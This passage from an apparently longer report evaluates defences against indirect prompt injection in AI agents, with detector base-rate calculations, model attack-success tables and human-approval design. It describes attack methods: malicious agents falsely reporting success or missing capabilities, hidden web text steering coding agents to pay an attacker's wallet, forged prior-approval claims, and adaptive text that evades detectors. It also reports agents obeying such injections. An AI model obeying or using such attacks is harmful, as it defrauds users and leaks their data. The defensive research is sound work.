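| Kaer with free text | 75.7%, 76.3%, 72.3% | 74.3%, 60.0%, 51.4% |
| ControlValve | 69.8%, 80.4%, 78.7% | 54.3%, 34.3%, 54.3% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0%, 47.8%, 50.1% | 91.4%, 78.6%, 84.3% |

The fixed list of failure reasons accounts for much of Kaer's advantage with the two GPT models. Allowing free text instead roughly tripled successful attacks with Sol and doubled them with Terra. The difference was smaller with DeepSeek, where Kaer was only slightly more secure than ControlValve and completed fewer tasks.

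Mallick and colleagues also report lower security scores for Kaer, 86.6% with Sol and 87.0% with Terra. The two sets of scores come from different tests. In the main test, the malicious agent could choose whether to report success or failure. The lower scores appear to come from a test in which it always reported success, which avoids the protected replanning step. Kaer passes the output of a successful subtask to the next agent, and that agent may obey an instruction inside it. The malicious agent can also do nothing and reply "Done".

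To close this route, the researchers added a language model that judges whether each output satisfies its instruction. This raised the security score to 96.8% with both GPT models. The judge reads the attacker's text, which Kaer's replanning was meant to avoid, but the attacker gains little by fooling it because it can only accept the output, as Kaer would have done without it, or reject it with reasons from the fixed list, which the agent could have reported itself.

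ControlValve and Kaer fail in different ways. With Sol, attackers got ControlValve to leave out a necessary agent in 80% of attempts and to stop early in 59%, while neither attack worked on Kaer. ControlValve's rules apply to the instructions the orchestrator gives, so they don't catch missing ones. But the rules were better than Kaer at stopping harmful instructions. An attack that locked a database succeeded 5% of the time against ControlValve and 20% against Kaer.

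Kaer also blocks facts that an honest agent would need to pass on. It could solve the same eight of the 14 tasks with both GPT models. Most of the other six required the planner to learn something during the work, such as where a figure was published, which the message "information not found" can't convey. Trident could carry such a detail behind a handle or offer the planner a choice of known locations.

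A malicious agent can still choose from the fixed list strategically. In the tests with Sol, the malicious agent got a subtask moved to a particular agent in 23% of attempts by falsely reporting that it lacked a capability. Mallick and colleagues also describe a slower attack, in which a malicious agent could repeatedly report a missing input to get the planner to send it other agents' results. The policies on who may receive which output still apply, so the damage depends on how strict they are.

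Since Kaer replans only after a failure, it is better suited to working around obstacles than to requests like the one about the caterer. An agent that opens the caterer's email has succeeded, so the new requests in it don't trigger a new plan and just go to the next agent as part of the output.

### Keeping results for later requests

A limit on one task's plan may not protect the next task. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that saves an invoice's details on Monday and is asked on Tuesday to pay it. If the planner reads the saved invoice, an instruction in it that failed to alter Monday's plan could alter Tuesday's. If only the payment tool reads it, a false account number can still misdirect the payment.

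Their system, SPA, stores each result with its integrity and confidentiality labels. Later planners see a description of the result, such as "an invoice from a certain company", but not its contents. For each request, the planner writes one complete plan before any tool runs. Software then traces the labels through the plan and rejects the plan if untrusted data would reach an argument that requires trusted data. SPA never replans within a request, so it can use old results safely but can't respond to a new one until the user's next request. Trident also protects later tasks by treating everything an earlier task wrote as untrusted.

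Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo-MQ, which they made by splitting AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. The planner was GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, and it couldn't read the results saved from earlier requests. When a later request needed one of those results, the plan still retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the label checks on.

The security results are less informative. The attack success rate was 0.2% with the label checks and only 0.3% without them. Even when later planners could read the saved contents, it was 0.6%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the standard AgentDojo attack they used is a weak test of instructions that lie dormant between requests. The label checks had a much clearer effect on benign utility, cutting it from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because many ordinary tasks, such as paying an invoice, involve acting on outside information.

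## How accurate must a detector be to be useful?

The accuracy a detector needs depends on how often attackers reach the agent and on what happens after an alarm. If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even for a detector that catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on only 1% of clean runs. Somebody will then have to investigate the false alarms or accept the loss of legitimate work.

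### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, and an attacker has planted text in 1 in every 1,000. The detector catches 90 of the 100 attacked runs. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, producing 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms are real.

Many detectors check every step, and each check can raise a false alarm. An AgentDyn task takes about seven steps. If a detector has a 1% false alarm rate per step and its errors are independent, it flags 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%, of clean runs. If it still catches 90 attacks, only about 1.3% of the runs it flags are real attacks.

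False alarms might instead cluster in the same few runs, which would reduce the number of flagged runs. In Liu's tests of text classifiers, they clustered only a little. Sheltron flagged 10.6% of harmless AgentDojo tool results and 28.9% of harmless tasks. If its errors had been independent, it would have flagged about 32% of harmless tasks, given AgentDojo's average of 3.5 steps per task.

Stefan Axelsson made the underlying argument in 1999 about intrusion detection systems, which search computer networks and logs for signs of a break-in. If an attacker reaches a share π of runs, and the detector flags a share *d* of attacked runs and a share *f* of clean ones, the share of alarms that are real is

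π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

When π is small, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate *f*. In the example with one check per run, catching every attack instead of 90% would raise that share only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while halving *f* would raise it to 15.3%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag at most 0.09% of clean runs. If it checks seven steps per run, that allows about one false alarm per 7,800 steps.

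AgentDojo is too small to show whether a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.09%. It has 97 user tasks, and a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% would take more than 3,000 clean runs without a false alarm.

### Checking only high-risk actions

A defender can avoid many false alarms by checking fewer actions. Suppose one clean run in ten includes exactly one high-risk action, such as a payment or a message to a new outside address, and the rest include none. Suppose every attack needs such an action to do harm. If the detector checks only these actions, with a 1% false alarm rate per check, it raises about 100 false alarms and still catches 90 attacks, so 47% of its alarms are real.

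The table shows how the share of alarms that are real changes with the frequency of attacks. In every case, the detector catches 90% of attacks and has a 1% false alarm rate per check.

| Runs with an attack | One check per run | Seven checks per run | High-risk actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 12% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 8% |

The figures in the last column are optimistic because some attacks don't need an action that the defender has listed as high-risk. For example, an agent can leak data by opening a web address. If a fifth of the attacks avoided the list, the detector would catch 72 of the 100 instead of 90. The share of alarms that are real would fall only from 47% to 42%, so someone looking just at the alarms might not notice the missed attacks.

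The detector may also make more mistakes on high-risk actions than on others, because a payment to a new account is harder to judge than a calendar search. If its false alarm rate on high-risk actions were 5%, only 15% of the alarms would be real.

A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be acceptable if a person reviews them. With one check per run and attacks in 1 of every 1,000 runs, reviewing the 1,089 alarms for two minutes each takes 36 hours and can stop 90 attacks. That is 24 minutes per attack, which is worthwhile if each attack would have sent $5,000 to a thief. If the software instead blocks every flagged run automatically, 999 legitimate tasks fail. Most of the strict defences tested on AgentDyn similarly prevented useful work.

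### How often attackers reach an agent

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, but real attackers do use indirect injections. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covers research by the security company Zscaler, which in July 2026 described two campaigns in which attackers pushed their own websites up the search results and hid instructions for AI agents in the pages.

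One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. Its hidden text told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, then directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. This injected sub-goal looks like replanning, because the agent has hit an obstacle and the page offers a way around it. Zscaler ran its own agent on the site with 26 models, and four made the payment.

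The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model made this mistake when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison. Checking the caterer's new bank details against the company's vendor records could help in the same way.

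Zscaler's research shows that these attacks exist, but doesn't give the share of agent runs that encounter one. Security companies count the attacks that their own products and researchers find, and the number of malicious pages is a poor measure of how often agents open them. The share must also vary between agents, since one that searches the web for software documentation is more exposed to the first campaign than one that reads only internal files.

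A company could estimate its own attack rate by having people inspect a random sample of runs, including ones the detector didn't flag. But if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 runs would contain only about three attacks. An average could also mislead, because an attacker might send the same email to every employee on one day and then nothing for months.

### How often current models obey

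An injection does harm only if the agent follows it. Developers publish test results on how often this happens in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's are the most useful here because they give success rates for different numbers of attempts. In the next table, the figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, those for Opus 4.8 in coding from a later VentureBeat article, and the rest from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security company that tests models.

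| Model | Test | Attempts per target | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

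The figures for coding and graphical computer use exclude Anthropic's additional safeguards. With those safeguards, the success rate in graphical computer use fell to 57.1% after 200 attempts on Opus 4.6, and the success rate in coding fell to 2.1% for a single attempt on Opus 4.8.

A success rate means little without the number of attempts, and the rate for one number of attempts doesn't determine the rate for another. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The actual rate was 63%, which suggests that some targets resist nearly every attack while others fail after a few attempts.

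Comparing models across these tests is also risky. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in one coding test, but 7% of single attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in another. The later attacks were probably stronger. The Gray Swan results suggest a large improvement between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, although the benchmark may have changed too. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios in which Anthropic tested it as a browser agent.

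More recent Claude models seem at least as resistant, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the smaller Haiku 5.5, released in October, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use.

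Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes the model as the company's most robust to date on an external injection benchmark. The card also reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. An attacker might exploit this by adding a line to the caterer's email saying that Jane has already approved the new account.

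TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when attacks arrived directly in the chat and a higher one when they arrived through tools and external content. The difference matters because the caterer's email reaches the agent through a tool.

A direct comparison between developers comes from Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*. They ran the OpenClaw agent on a real server with working test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet that held a small balance. They wrote 169 attacks with goals such as forwarding a summary of the inbox or turning off the firewall, and counted how often each of five models achieved the attacker's goal:

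| Model | Group chats (15 attacks) | Email (50) | Local documents (50) | Code repositories (4) | Public web tutorials (50) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

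The group chat attacks always worked because OpenClaw passed messages from anyone in the group to the model under the user's role tag, so a model trained to trust its user had little chance of recognising them as outside content. The totals also depend on how many attacks the researchers wrote for each source, so they don't predict how often an agent in normal use would obey an attacker.

A more resistant model also makes a detector's alarms less likely to prevent harm. Suppose the agent obeys 2% of injections, so only two of the 100 attacked runs in the example would do harm. A detector that looks for harmful actions would catch 1.8 of them on average and raise the same 999 false alarms. Only about 1 alarm in 550 would prevent any harm, and at two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend about 18 hours for each harmful run prevented. That could still be worthwhile for an agent that makes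 large payments, but hardly for one that sends routine messages.

The 2% rate is only an example, although Opus 5 had that rate on the Gray Swan benchmark after 15 attempts. The rate may be much higher for requests that fit the user's task, like the caterer's. A detector that searches the text for injections would have more to find, because it can also flag attacks that the agent ignores. Flagging those attacks doesn't prevent immediate harm, but it can help the defender block the sender or remove the text before the agent saves it to memory.

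### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Most detection rates come from attacks that researchers wrote before testing the detector. A real attacker can find out which attempts fail and change them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. It concluded that a defence tested only on fixed attacks should not be considered robust.

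MELON stopped nearly all fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker from the AttriGuard paper beat it in 82% of cases. The two tests used different models and attacks, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Detectors that examine a model's internal state have the same weakness. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers added optimised text to their injections to evade detectors that, like TaskTracker, use a model's activations to detect task drift.

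When attackers adapt to a detector, it catches fewer attacks but raises just as many false alarms. If the detector in the first example caught only 20% of attacks, it would still raise 999 false alarms, and the share of alarms that were real attacks would fall from 8% to 2%.

"Adaptive" can describe an attacker who knows how the defence works or one who revises each attempt after seeing the result. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two and gives its attacker both advantages. A sound test should do the same, because an attacker who knows about a text classifier but gets only one attempt may still be easy to stop.

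The test should also specify how many attempts and what feedback the attacker gets. In the web agent benchmark, the attacker can question the defended agent for up to ten rounds and may see the defence's explanations for its decisions. The benchmark includes a separate search for new attacks against each defence, since text that evades one may fail against another. It also measures attacks transferred from a different agent, which tests what an attacker can do without access to the target.

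A test that gives the attacker unlimited attempts can be too severe. Suppose each version of an injection has a 2% chance of persuading the agent and, independently, a 10% chance of escaping the detector. One attempt then succeeds 0.2% of the time, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds about 18% of the time. The 100 attempts would also set off about 90 alarms. A defender who noticed that they all came from one sender could cut the attacker off early, but an attacker who practised on a private copy of the agent would raise no alarms until the real attempt.

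Researchers need to run the detector on many clean tasks at the threshold they used for the attacks, and to report how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an injection. Some clean tasks should require the agent to follow a third party's request. Otherwise, a detector could score well by flagging every third-party request.

### When more training attacks don't help

Developers often train an agent's model on successful attacks so that it resists new ones. He, Wang and colleagues found a case in which the tool that found more successful attacks didn't produce a more resistant model. They used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Each tool trains its own language model to write injections and rewards it when one succeeds. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies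 with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on.

| Attack tool | Success rate before training | Successful attacks collected | Success of the strongest new attack after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The model trained on more attacks was therefore easier to hijack than the one trained on fewer. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the last column represents 19 and 11 successes out of 40 tasks. That difference could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried. The 40 tasks were also unusually vulnerable, because the team chose tasks where simple attacks had already fooled the original model.

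He, Wang and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a method that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it tends to repeat that method in different words. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text counts as variety. The model may then learn to resist thousands of versions of a few methods and remain vulnerable to others. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, since the two tools' attacks probably differed in more than number and variety.

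The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for successful attacks that use a new method. It then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. The agent gets feedback on individual words of its reasoning and actions instead of a single score for the whole run. This is meant to stop it from learning to give up whenever something looks suspicious.

Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. When attackers could revise their text about 250 times, they succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks, depending on the model. Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of clean tasks before the training and 65.0% after, so the extra resistance didn't come from refusing tasks.

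A large number of training attacks is therefore weak evidence of protection, including for detectors trained on successful attacks. A developer could better estimate a detector's protection by keeping whole methods of attack out of the training data and measuring how well the detector catches attacks that use them.

### Sending alarms to people

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer always makes the right decision. A reviewer who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may start approving requests without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. If the reviewer wrongly approved 30% of the 90 attacks that the detector catches in the first example, the company would stop only 63.

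We can learn little from tests of agents about how quickly this happens, because the tests usually replace the person with a fixed rule, as the Trident and DRIFT experiments did. A real person's decisions may get worse over a day, or depend on how clearly the screen shows what is unusual about the request.

LivePI includes a defence that seems to need little of the user's attention. It first searches incoming text for suspicious patterns. A second layer then applies fixed rules to each proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it for review. The rules cover the call's arguments as well as the tool, so they can allow a command that lists files but stop one that reads passwords. Zhao and colleagues added seven rules for the sensitive resources in their tests, such as the cryptocurrency wallet.

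With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% to zero. On 123 ordinary tasks with 899 tool calls, it sent eight calls for review and blocked one. Zhao and colleagues describe this as low friction because the defence interrupted 1% of calls. But the agent made about seven calls per task, so the nine interruptions could have affected up to 7% of tasks. At this rate, if 1 run in 1,000 were attacked, the user would face about 73 interrupted calls for every attacked run.

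The review rate would probably be higher in an office. Zhao and colleagues warn that their custom rules didn't cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks, and that more sensitive resources or more rules could lead to more reviews. They also designed the rules for the attacks in LivePI and tested the defence on only one model. The attack success rate of zero counts calls sent for review as stopped, which is correct only if the reviewer rejects them.

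More flexible agents can ask for approval much more often. On the ReplanInject tasks where outside content determined the actions, FIDES with Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked about twice per run. At one attack per 1,000 runs, that would be about 2,000 requests for each attack, and many people would try to turn them off.

Some products let users turn off approvals. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, found by Manifold Security, that let another browser extension fake a user's click and make the agent read private email and documents. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, because the agent then read the data silently. The attack used a forged click instead of injected text, but turning off approvals would also remove the user's chance to stop the caterer's fraudulent payment.

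Attackers can also try to bypass the reviewer. Several of the LivePI attacks included a false record of earlier approvals or told the agent that it didn't need to confirm the action again. Software can defeat this tactic by accepting approval only through its own screen, never from text that the agent has read.

Asking less often also leaves the user more time to examine each request. For the caterer's invoice, the software could compare the account number with the one in the vendor records and ask for approval only if the two don't match. A user who saw only "Pay caterer?" would have no reason to refuse, so the approval screen could show both numbers and label the new one as coming from an email.
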